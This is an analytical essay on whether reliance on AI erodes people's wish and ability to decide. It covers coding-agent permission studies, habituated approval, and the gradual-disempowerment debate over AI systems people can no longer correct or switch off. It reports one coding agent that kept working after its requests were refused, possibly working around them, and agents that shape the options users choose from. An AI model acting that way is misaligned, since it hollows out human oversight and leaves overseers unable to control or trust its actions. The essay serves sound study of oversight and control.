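No study has turned up that tests whether using AI weakens the wish to decide, but three randomised trials from 2026 suggest that one would be feasible. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), regular ChatGPT users installed a browser extension that could block 36 AI services, and researchers followed up two weeks after the trial to see whether any changes had lasted. The longest study in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) assigned 1,400 American adults to one of three kinds of AI or to none. Those with an AI had 12 conversations with it over three weeks, and the researchers measured every week whether they preferred personal advice from AI or from people. *AI emotional support is better only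 when chosen* (2026) includes a month-long study, run with OpenAI, that tested whether people's preferences changed over daily conversations.

None of these trials measured how much people value the right to decide. A person may come to prefer an AI's advice to a friend's and still insist on making the decision herself.

The American survey of everyday tasks hints that people can use AI regularly and still want to decide for themselves. Most participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* already used AI systems often and still wanted to keep part of most tasks for themselves. But the researchers did not know what these people had wanted before they started using AI. They recommend following users over time to see whether their limits change after successes and failures.

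### What experienced users do

The best field data on delegation come from Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. When Anthropic collected the data, the agent asked permission for each action unless the user changed the settings. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from the moment the agent starts working until it stops.)

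Anthropic interprets the more frequent interruptions as a change in how people supervise. People who let the agent run have to step in when it goes wrong, which those who approve every step in advance rarely need to do. This fits learned trust well, since people who had lost all interest in controlling the work would have no obvious reason to interrupt it more.

The rise in interruptions is also consistent with a weaker desire for control, because people interrupt for reasons unrelated to enjoying the decision. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing information or corrections, and 17% came when the agent was slow or doing too much. Only 7% came from people who wanted to take the next step themselves. A programmer who cared only about the finished code would still make the first two kinds of interruption, and would probably make more of them once she stopped approving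 each step. The rise is therefore good evidence that users still care about results, but it doesn't reliably show how much they value deciding.

Some of the difference between new and experienced users may also come from who keeps using the agent. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day or more. People who disliked leaving work to an agent had probably stopped using it long before reaching that number. Others may have wanted automatic approval from the start and only later found the setting.

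Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, and staff interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Learned trust would be enough to explain this, since people have less to correct when the agent makes fewer mistakes.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a language model to attribute each decision in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions to the user or the agent. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do the work. People motivated by what Ferreira and colleagues call self-reliance, the wish to have their own decisions carried out, might be content with this division.

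Users who showed the most expertise delegated more per instruction. A typical instruction from an expert set off 12 actions, compared with 5 for a novice. If people delegated mainly because they could no longer decide for themselves, one would expect novices to delegate more. Experts may delegate more because they can say exactly what they want and recognise a bad result.

### Approving without reading

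A user who turns on automatic approval has at least made a choice. Others keep manual approval but stop reading what they approve. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. Among the 107 who answered questions about permissions:

- 47.7% said they read requests carefully
- 33.6% said they had become less careful over time
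- 20.6% approved requests by default
- 22.4% refused to give blanket permission and wanted the agent to ask each time

One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but got used to approving the requests, which all looked alike, and said "after that, I stopped caring". Another approved requests without reading anything because they had only three hours to deliver some work. Salerno and colleagues conclude that developers of these tools should not treat repeated approval as evidence of what a user wants.

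More than half of the practitioners also said they would never give an agent administrator rights or access to sensitive data, and 56.1% wanted more detailed control over what agents could do. These are self-reports from volunteers, who may have stronger opinions about permissions than most, but they suggest that people can pay less attention to requests and still want control over the important ones.

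Anthropic published figures on the same problem in August 2026, when it replaced manual approval with an automated check as the default on several plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests, which could be sensible because most commands are harmless. The company also hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

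Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and the testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who clicked fastest may have reached 50 requests soonest. Still, if repetition caused the fall, it did so within a single session. Fatigue can set in that quickly, but it seems unlikely that people's desire for control could change so much in a few hours.

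Users also rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. They may have found more problems in the plans than in the commands, but the contrast shows that a person who clicks through dozens of commands may still care what the agent sets out to do.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people on the code-sharing site GitHub over a longer period. Each had reviewed at least ten changes proposed by coding agents. These reviewers approved 30.1% of the time in the earlier half of their reviews and 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review among the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 among the latest tenth. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects, so reviewers did not simply become more lenient.

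Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely cause, meaning that reviewers got used to approving and inspected less. They argue that reviewers who had good reason to trust the code would approve more of it but inspect it just as closely. That is hard to accept, since the programmer with the 10-second checks inspects less because she has good reason to trust the agent. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the reduction may be rational and that they could not measure whether the code had improved. Reviewers may also have learned which tasks to give to agents, which would have improved the code they saw.

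Overload could also have contributed. The median time between a proposal and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which Yu and colleagues attribute mostly to longer queues. As the queue grows, every careful review delays other work, so keeping control becomes harder to justify even for someone who values it as much as before.

### Delegating again when it pays

First results from experiments by Inês Terrucha and Nils Köbis, described by RC Trust, suggest that people respond to what delegating to AI earns them, rather than delegating purely out of habit. Participants played four games in which their own interests could conflict with other people's, and could let an AI agent play for them. In all four games, they were more likely to delegate again if delegating had earned them more, and less likely if playing themselves had earned them more.

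People may also delegate without coming to like it. After the group games that Han and colleagues reviewed, most participants still preferred playing for themselves to delegating.

These experiments were short, and participants could compare what they earned by deciding with what they earned by delegating. Outside the laboratory, people who always delegate rarely find out how they would have done themselves, although people who decide for themselves can often look up how the AI system would have done. Suppose an investor picks her own funds for one bad year, then lets an AI system pick them and earns 6% a year from then on. She never learns that her own picks would have earned 8%. Learning from results could therefore lead people to start delegating and to continue, even if their wish to decide never changed.

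### What people hand over in conversation

Someone asking a chatbot about a relationship may be handing over a more personal decision than a programmer does. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, during one week in December 2025. Language models rated each conversation from "none" to "severe" on three risks:

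- reality distortion, where the assistant could lead the user to believe something false
- value judgment distortion, where the user leaves moral judgments to the assistant
- action distortion, where the user leaves it decisions or actions that depend on personal values

Severe cases of each kind occurred in 0.01% to 0.1% of conversations. The most common was reality distortion, at 0.076%, or about 1,100 conversations in the sample. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least one moderate or severe risk, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. The ratings are rough. They were within one level of a human rater's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so this is a lenient test.

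Action distortion is the closest of the three to delegation. Users asked what to do or what to say to a partner, and often accepted a complete message unchanged. In most of these conversations, the user kept returning for the next instruction but did not hand over increasingly important decisions. About 0.018% of all conversations showed signs that someone had acted against their own values. Some users had sent messages drafted by the AI and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

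Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend by rating another 500,000 conversations on which users had left a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common, rising sharply around June 2025. The rise also appeared within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics cannot fully explain it. But the people leaving feedback may have changed. As models make fewer simple errors, fewer users complain about such errors, and personal conversations make up more of the remaining feedback. The researchers also could not follow individuals across conversations, so they could not tell whether anyone had become more willing to hand over decisions.

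Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe risk. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this might reflect a lasting human desire to defer, though users may just like being agreed with. Ratings were well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values. This is partly true by definition, because the researchers counted regret as one of those signs, but it shows that people are sometimes unhappy later with what they handed over.

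Sharma and colleagues distinguish deference from disempowerment. They define a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgments are not really her own, or her actions conflict with her values. An investor who gladly lets an AI system manage her funds and gets what she wants has deferred to it without being disempowered. An investor who picks every fund herself, but based on false claims from a chatbot, is disempowered although she has delegated nothing. People could therefore lose interest in deciding without changing the rates that Sharma and colleagues measured, and those rates could rise even if people cared about control as much as ever.

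### Keeping the final say

The testers who approved dangerous commands had formal authority over every action, since none could go ahead without their consent. But by approving commands without reading them, they left the real authority to the agent. If being asked is enough to satisfy people's wish to decide, that wish does little to prevent this.

Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. When they could set rules in advance, they mostly chose to have the agent ask them at the time. But when agents did more than they should have, it was usually because a person had explicitly approved the action.

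Refusing an AI agent's requests does not always restore control. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking but kept working. The practitioner could not tell whether the agent had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusals.

Real authority can also shift to the agent before anyone is asked to approve anything. In 35% of the cases where Claude Code stopped work on its own, it did so to offer the user a choice between approaches it had proposed. A classifier may count the user's choice as her planning decision, even though the agent chose the options. The 70% of planning decisions attributed to users may therefore overstate their influence. Park makes the same point about managers who choose from options that an AI system has drawn up.

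Schlonsak, Jetter and Matthies (2026) argue that language models shape which options people can see, and that each further delegation makes it harder to opt out or reverse course. Over time, they argue, people keep the ability to decide but use it less. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not present it as a measurement of how often this happens.

The best-known evidence that a little control makes people much more willing to use an algorithm comes from *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018). Participants predicted students' scores on a maths test, on a scale from 1 to 100, and earned more for accurate forecasts. They could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which was wrong by about 17 points on average. Only about a third chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three quarters when they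 could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points.

In a second experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues varied how much people could adjust the model's forecasts. People were about as willing to use the model when they could adjust its forecasts by 2 points as when they could adjust them by 10. A 2-point adjustment can only slightly reduce an average error of 17 points, so people probably did not want the ability to adjust forecasts mainly to improve their accuracy. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people want some control but are not very sensitive to how much they get.

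This fits the findings of Normann and colleagues, whose sellers were more willing to adopt a pricing algorithm they could override, and of Estache and colleagues, whose students stopped insisting on their own answer when a lottery might still use it. None of these studies measured what people would pay for a small say versus a large one. But if people value the first bit of control nearly as much as the rest, a company could satisfy most of their wish to decide with a button that changes very little. Measured willingness to pay for control could then stay at 5% while people's influence over the outcome shrank.

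### When losing control makes people want it more

Using AI could also strengthen the wish to decide. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966 that people who feel they are losing a freedom want to restore it and find the lost option more attractive, a response he called reactance. In one experiment, Brehm and colleagues had students rate several records and told some of them they could choose one to keep. When these students learned that the record they had ranked third was no longer available, they rated it more highly than before, while students who had never expected to choose did not.

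There is also an ordinary economic reason to expect the same result. Freundt and colleagues suggest that each extra choice is worth less to people who already make many. If so, people who have delegated most of their decisions should value the remaining ones more.

Reactance depends on people expecting a freedom and noticing that something threatens it. A programmer who turns on automatic approval has made that choice herself and can reverse it, so she has little to react against. The same is true of someone who gradually stops reading approval requests. Reactance is more likely when an employer orders staff to follow an AI system, or when a company changes a default that people were used to. Anthropic's change in August 2026 left users free to return to manual approval, and the number who do so would be a rough measure of how strongly people react. Some, though, will switch because they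 think they can catch errors that the automated check misses.

Even when people react to losing control, the reaction may not last. Wortman and Brehm argued in 1975 that people who lose control first try harder to regain it, but become passive if they fail often enough. Deci and Ryan expected something similar when psychological needs go unmet. A trial might therefore show an increase in the value people place on control if researchers measure it a week after the loss, but a decrease if they measure it after a year.

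## How many separate handovers could add up to gradual disempowerment

People may each have good reasons to delegate to AI and still collectively end up with less influence than any of them wanted. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues make this case in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), arguing that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state even if no AI system ever tried to take it. Their argument is a chain of reasoning about the future, and the experiments on control are relevant to only part of it.

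### Why institutions might stop serving people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the premise that governments, markets and other large institutions serve people fairly well, but not automatically. People influence these institutions deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because institutions need their work. A state funded by income tax has a reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and willing to pay. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees but would add another source of influence, the ability to rebel, which he also expects to fade.

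One reason institutions look after people is that they depend on human labour and thought. They lose this reason if AI does the work better or more cheaply. A state that lived mainly on taxes from AI profits, for example, could neglect its citizens without losing revenue. Kulveit and colleagues expect that deliberate influence, such as voting, would also weaken as this dependence declined.

Competition speeds this up. Firms and governments that insist on human decisions lose ground to those that don't, much like the shopkeepers who paid to keep control of their prices. The effects also spread from one part of society to another. A company that saves money by replacing staff with AI can spend some of it lobbying for laws that let it replace more, and persuading the public to approve. The laws and attitudes that might have protected people then weaken when people need them most. Kulveit and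 colleagues conclude that people could eventually lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and might not even be able to secure their own survival.

People could lose influence well before AI systems work alone. Sharma and colleagues expect that workers will first compete with teams that combine people with AI assistants. If those teams are more efficient but reflect human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want while people still do part of it.

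Separate handovers may also go to the same delegate. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) warns that a few models from a few companies could in effect make decisions that millions of people used to make. For example, if a hundred shopkeepers each let the same model set their prices, one judgment about the local market replaces a hundred different ones.

### Where the wish to decide comes in

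This argument does not depend on whether people enjoy making decisions, but if they do, that preference could slow the process. They would keep deciding for themselves, and so keep using their skills, until the AI was better by more than the control premium. As long as some people know how to do the job without AI, others can take their decisions back more easily.

The experiments provide evidence only for the delay, and only for small decisions. Suppose an AI system starts out level with a person and improves by 5 percentage points a year relative to her. A premium of 5%, as in the experiment with two equally good lotteries, would delay her handover by one year. A premium of 16.7%, as in the delegation game, would delay it by a little over three years, and faster AI improvement would shorten both delays.

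### How everyone can gain by delegating and still lose

A person who keeps a decision instead of delegating it to AI gives something up for the satisfaction of making it herself. Keeping it may also help other people stay influential, but she has little reason to consider that benefit when she decides how much to give up.

Suppose a town has 100 shopkeepers who set their own prices. Pricing software would earn each of them 10 dollars more a day, and each values setting prices personally at 4 dollars a day. While most of them can manage without the software, the company that sells it has to treat them well, and the town council asks their advice because they understand local trade. Each time a shopkeeper hands pricing over to the software, the shopkeepers' position weakens slightly and every one of them loses 10 cents a day, including the one who delegated.

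The table shows how much better or worse off one shopkeeper would be, in dollars a day, than if everyone kept control.

| | The other 99 keep control | The other 99 delegate |
|---|---|---|
| She keeps control | 0 | −9.90 |
| She delegates | +5.90 | −4.00 |

Whatever the others do, she is 5.90 dollars better off if she delegates. But if all 100 delegate, each ends up 4 dollars worse off than if nobody had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises without anyone in the town making a mistake, being deceived or ceasing to care about control.

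To see how much the wish to decide helps, let g be the daily gain from delegating, v the value of deciding, and h the cost of one handover to each of N shopkeepers. A shopkeeper delegates when

g > v + h

but her handover makes the town as a whole better off only when

g > v + N × h

With these numbers, she delegates once the software earns her more than $4.10 extra, but the town gains only if she earns more than $14 extra. If she placed no value on deciding, v would be zero and the thresholds would fall to $0.10 and $10. The gap is $9.90 either way, because it is the cost to the other 99 shopkeepers. Valuing control therefore delays harmful handovers but does not make people take account of the harm to others.

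The problem gets worse in larger groups. If a handover costs each of a million people a thousandth of a cent, it costs them 10 dollars in total, but the person who delegates would never notice her share.

The example assumes that h is positive, but nobody has measured h. It could be negative in some settings, such as the bargaining games, where other people's AI delegates may have made better offers to everyone. People who paid to keep control would then be delegating less than would be best for themselves and for others.

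Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, reaches a similar conclusion about knowledge. Relying on AI may suit each user, but if enough people do it without communicating or following common rules, their shared standards of knowledge can decline. Hila's model is also theoretical, but it suggests when people might avoid this outcome. The economist Mancur Olson argued that members of large groups have more reason to leave the effort to others, while Elinor Ostrom found that people who deal with each other repeatedly and can talk often manage to cooperate. A hundred shopkeepers who meet every week might therefore reach an agreement that a million strangers using the same app probably would not.

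### People who cannot afford to refuse

The shopkeepers delegated willingly, since they could have kept their prices and stayed in business. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) expects competition to leave many people without that choice. He describes a chief executive whose rivals use AI to make faster and better decisions, and a military commander whose enemy does the same. Both may have to follow advice they don't understand, until their job consists of clicking to approve it.

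Aguirre also describes a more pleasant route. People enjoy having an assistant that does their tedious work, and as the assistant becomes more reliable, it feels natural to leave more decisions to it. He thinks these people could also eventually find that they are no longer in charge of much and can't switch the systems off.

People who delegate to AI because they enjoy it may do so more slowly if they also like making their own decisions. That preference does little to slow the executive, who would lose her company if she acted on it. She might welcome a law that limited delegation, because if her rivals had to obey it too, she could go back to making her own decisions. Someone who enjoys using her AI assistant would lose something she likes, so she might welcome the law only if she thought the harm from other people's delegation was worse.

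### From dependence to permanent loss

A society can depend heavily on AI without having lost control for good. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define permanent disempowerment as the lasting loss of both meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and any realistic way to restore it. They divide the route to it into steps:

- people transfer important authority to AI
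- they lose meaningful influence
- they lose the realistic means of getting it back

Each step needs its own evidence, so Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between how much influence people have at a given time, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the probability that they will keep or regain that influence. The distinction is useful, although neither quantity has an agreed method of measurement.

Suppose two cities let AI systems run their budgets. One keeps accountants who draw up a rival budget every year, and it can cancel the contract at a month's notice. The other has dismissed its accountants, and only the supplier can read the city's records. People in both cities might have equally little influence over this year's budget, but those in the first are much more likely to regain that influence. Experiments on the control premium help predict whether a city would hand over its budget, but not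 whether it could take the budget back ten years later.

People may lose the ability to challenge AI decisions because they lose skills they don't use. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes this as a feedback loop in institutions. Human deliberation is slow compared with AI, so an institution under pressure bypasses it. Its staff then get less practice and lose standing, which makes them worse at judging what the AI proposes. Deliberation then looks even less worthwhile, so the institution delegates more. Sahoo thinks a bias towards visible crises makes this worse, because the latest emergency keeps pulling experts away from preparing for distant problems. In the end, people still vote and officials still sign budgets, but nobody can effectively challenge the AI's decisions.

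The same loop could trap a single shopkeeper. Suppose she would earn 100 by setting her own prices and 106 by letting software set them. The 6% gain exceeds her control premium of 5%, so she delegates. If lack of practice then reduces her earning power by 3% each year, after five years she would earn only 86 on her own. The software would earn 23% more than that, even if it had not improved. If she had come to miss deciding and her control premium had risen to 16.7%, she would still delegate.

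In Sahoo's simulation, which assumes that AI can already match people across most intellectual work, human capacity falls to the point of no return within 15 to 20 years. Measures such as procedures for contesting AI decisions delay this to 25 to 35 years but do not prevent it. These numbers depend on how quickly capacity decays in the model, so they are more useful for illustrating the mechanism than for predicting its speed. Sahoo's conclusion that the measures only delay the outcome also assumes that institutions never decide to pay to rebuild what they have lost.

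### Whether a faithful AI would extend people's influence

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, argues that delegating to an AI system might give a person more influence over the world if the system does what she wants better than she could. It holds that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that refusing to hand over decisions to AI that shares human aims could be a grave mistake. It also argues that people would still own the capital after they stopped earning wages, and could have AI invest it for them.

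Some models of group decisions support this view. Han and colleagues describe simulations in which delegating to artificial representatives spread influence more equally, satisfied minorities more often and came closer to giving different groups what they were entitled to. A citizen with no time to read planning proposals could gain influence if an AI system read them and argued for her interests.

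Kulveit replied in *Also very rough response* that it matters whom the AI serves. He expects AI systems in a government to serve the government as an institution, with officials approving what the systems propose. If the systems served the president personally instead, a republic would turn into something like a dictatorship. He also doubts that ownership protects people, because property rights last only as long as the state enforces them.

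Kulveit cites the British king as an example of formal power without real power. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he has little say in how the money is spent. Another participant in the discussion objected that kings did not lose their power through quiet drift. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and later kings gave up powers partly because they remembered his execution. The example therefore shows that formal authority can outlast real authority, but not that people would give up real authority without a fight.

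Even an assistant that serves its user perfectly can weaken other people. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated grid-like worlds in which an assistant helped one agent while a bystander shared the space. The bystander lost some of its power to act in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated worlds, depending on the assistant's aims and abilities. These were simple simulations without human participants, but they show how the cost h in the shopkeeper example could arise when every assistant does exactly what its user wants.

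*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most people could lose influence but expects a small group to keep it. It guesses that, if people can make AI systems do what they want, everyone losing power is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI with the wrong aims. It questions why the leaders of a few states and companies would let themselves lose control when AI could warn them and help them reach agreements. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied in the same exchange that leaders might fail to agree on how to share the benefits of cooperating, or might accept losing control later in return for a century of wealth and power.

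The disagreement makes less difference to most people than it seems to, since they would lose influence in either case. It does affect what their wish for control could achieve. Leaders who enjoy power over others have a strong reason to keep the final say for themselves, but that would not protect anyone else's influence.

### Whether people could take decisions back

A gradual process gives people time to notice and react, and they have more reason to react as they lose more influence. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests leaving much of the work on the problem until later, when people will understand it better and have more capable AI to help.

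Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that scenarios of gradual disempowerment, such as that of Kulveit and colleagues, count the feedback that worsens the loss of human influence but leave out the feedback that would slow it. Because people interpret what is happening to them, organise and resist, he would expect conflict over AI well before they had lost most of their influence. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a technology opening a door and people deciding whether to go through it. He thinks one of the missing mechanisms is reactance, the urge to win back a threatened freedom.

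This is a serious gap in the argument, but resistance works only if people notice the loss while they can still reverse it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that in military systems, small reductions in human control may go undetected until people have given up authority. It proposes tracking control over time so that researchers could detect a decline before its worst effects. Programmers who gradually stop reading what their coding agents ask them to approve might not notice much of a loss either.

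Reversing a handover can also be hard, even when everyone wants to. Hila draws on the economist Brian Arthur, who showed that people may stick with an inferior technology because many others already use it. If wholesalers dealt only with shops that used pricing software, a shopkeeper who went back to setting her own prices might have nothing to sell. Park points out that standard theories of delegation assume an organisation can always revise what it has delegated. This is reasonable for a subordinate whom a manager can overrule or replace, but less so for a system the whole organisation is built around.

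Jedlička is probably right that the process would be less smooth than Kulveit and colleagues suggest. Whether resistance would succeed depends on whether people keep the necessary skills, records and legal powers, and they have to do so before they know they will need them.

### What control costs and what it protects

Keeping decisions in human hands also harms some people. If a doctor enjoys making diagnoses and refuses to use a better system, her patients suffer most of the harm. Sahoo accepts that keeping people able to govern requires some inefficiency, but this does not settle how much to accept. Suppose a country gave up 5% of its income every year to keep control, and this removed all risk of losing everything. If the country cared only about its average income, the sacrifice would be worthwhile only if the risk had been greater than 5%. If keeping control removed only part of the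 risk, the risk would have to be higher still.

People's control premium also isn't highest for the decisions that best protect their influence, so they could keep the decisions they enjoy and still lose the ones that give them influence. In the American survey of everyday tasks, participants wanted less automation of emotional support than of personal finance. They may have good reasons, but handing over millions of investment decisions would probably shift more power in society than handing over millions of conversations about personal troubles.

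Mowshowitz raises a different doubt, about the argument's starting point. He thinks existing institutions often serve people badly, and that societies get by because they have plenty of wealth to waste. Kulveit and colleagues say they do not regard today's institutions as just, only as responsive enough for people to have something to lose. This answers part of the objection, but if institutions already ignore most people, those people have less influence to lose and less chance of getting a government to act for them.

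A final objection is that the argument doesn't need the wish to decide. If AI makes human work unnecessary and those who refuse to delegate lose out to competitors, people lose influence whether or not they enjoy deciding. In the shopkeeper example, the wish to decide only raises the gain at which everyone delegates from $0.10 to $4.10 a day. This objection seems correct. The preference affects when handovers happen, and a delay is useful mainly if people use it to change the rules.

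If only one shopkeeper keeps control, she gives up 5.90 dollars a day, but voting for a rule that binds all 100 shopkeepers costs her almost nothing. People who would not pay much for control in a market might therefore still vote to protect it. This is speculative because wanting to make one's own decisions is different from wanting to restrict everyone's, and the pairs in the experiment by Doerrenberg and colleagues were reluctant to limit other people's choices.

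### Rules that do not rely on private preferences

A tax could correct the shopkeepers' incentives directly. If each shopkeeper had to pay 9.90 dollars a day to use the software, which is what one handover costs the other 99 together, she would delegate only when the town as a whole gained. Kulveit and colleagues propose a progressive tax on revenue from AI, with the proceeds going to people. This would be cruder, because revenue doesn't measure lost influence. Mowshowitz supports trying it but asks how tax officials would tell AI income from human income once most people work under AI direction.

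**Decisions reserved for people.** Kulveit and colleagues also suggest laws that require human oversight of key decisions and limit what AI systems may own. Sahoo goes further and wants people to deliberate over the most important government decisions rather than simply adopt an AI's recommendation, even if the AI would decide better, so that they stay able to govern. He would also give long-term planning bodies budgets that only a supermajority could change. Some existing law points in this direction. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. One exception is for people who explicitly consent, although they can still ask for a human to intervene. The right therefore protects individuals who object to automated decisions, but it doesn't limit how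 many people consent to them.

The main drawbacks of reserving decisions for people are delay and worse results wherever the AI is better. Mowshowitz expects countries that do this to come under pressure from those that don't. He also doubts that oversight means much if the overseers can't follow the AI's reasoning and expect to lose their jobs for slowing things down. A law that requires only a human signature would preserve people's formal authority but leave real authority with the AI. To preserve both, the law would have to pay for people with enough time and knowledge to reach their own view.

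**Veto periods.** A law could instead let AI decide but delay its decisions so that people had time to block them. This costs less than having people make every decision, but it works only if someone checks. Suppose a company's AI system makes purchases of 100,000 dollars each, one in 200 of which would lose the whole sum, and waiting two days costs 300 dollars per purchase. If reviewers caught every bad purchase, the wait would prevent an average loss of 500 dollars per purchase. If they caught only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, it would prevent a loss of 68 dollars. The wait covers its cost only if they catch at least 60%. Veto periods therefore make most sense for rare decisions that are hard to undo, where a mistake does far more harm than a delay and reviewers have few enough cases to read them properly. No published trial appears to have tested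 them as a protection against gradual disempowerment.

Where competition forces people to delegate, a rule has to bind their competitors as well. Within one country an ordinary law can do this, but a private agreement, such as one between shopkeepers not to use pricing software, might break competition law. Agreement between countries is harder because each side fears that the other will go ahead. Aguirre proposes hard limits on the computing power that developers can use to train and run AI. The United States and China would each have to decide that they did not want uncontrollable AI, and then agree on how to check that the other was complying. He thinks this is feasible because very few companies can make the specialised chips, which could contain security features that enforce the rules, but he says the political will is lacking.

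Such limits would mean giving up some of the benefits of more powerful AI, and whoever controlled the chips' security features would gain considerable power. They would also do little about handovers to existing AI, since a pricing system needs far less computing power than Aguirre's cap would allow. Mowshowitz thinks that coordinating to restrict how people use AI would be much harder than coordinating to pause its development, because it would involve nearly every firm and government instead of a few developers. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is more hopeful about agreements between the leading states and companies, since there are few of them and they will deal with each other repeatedly.
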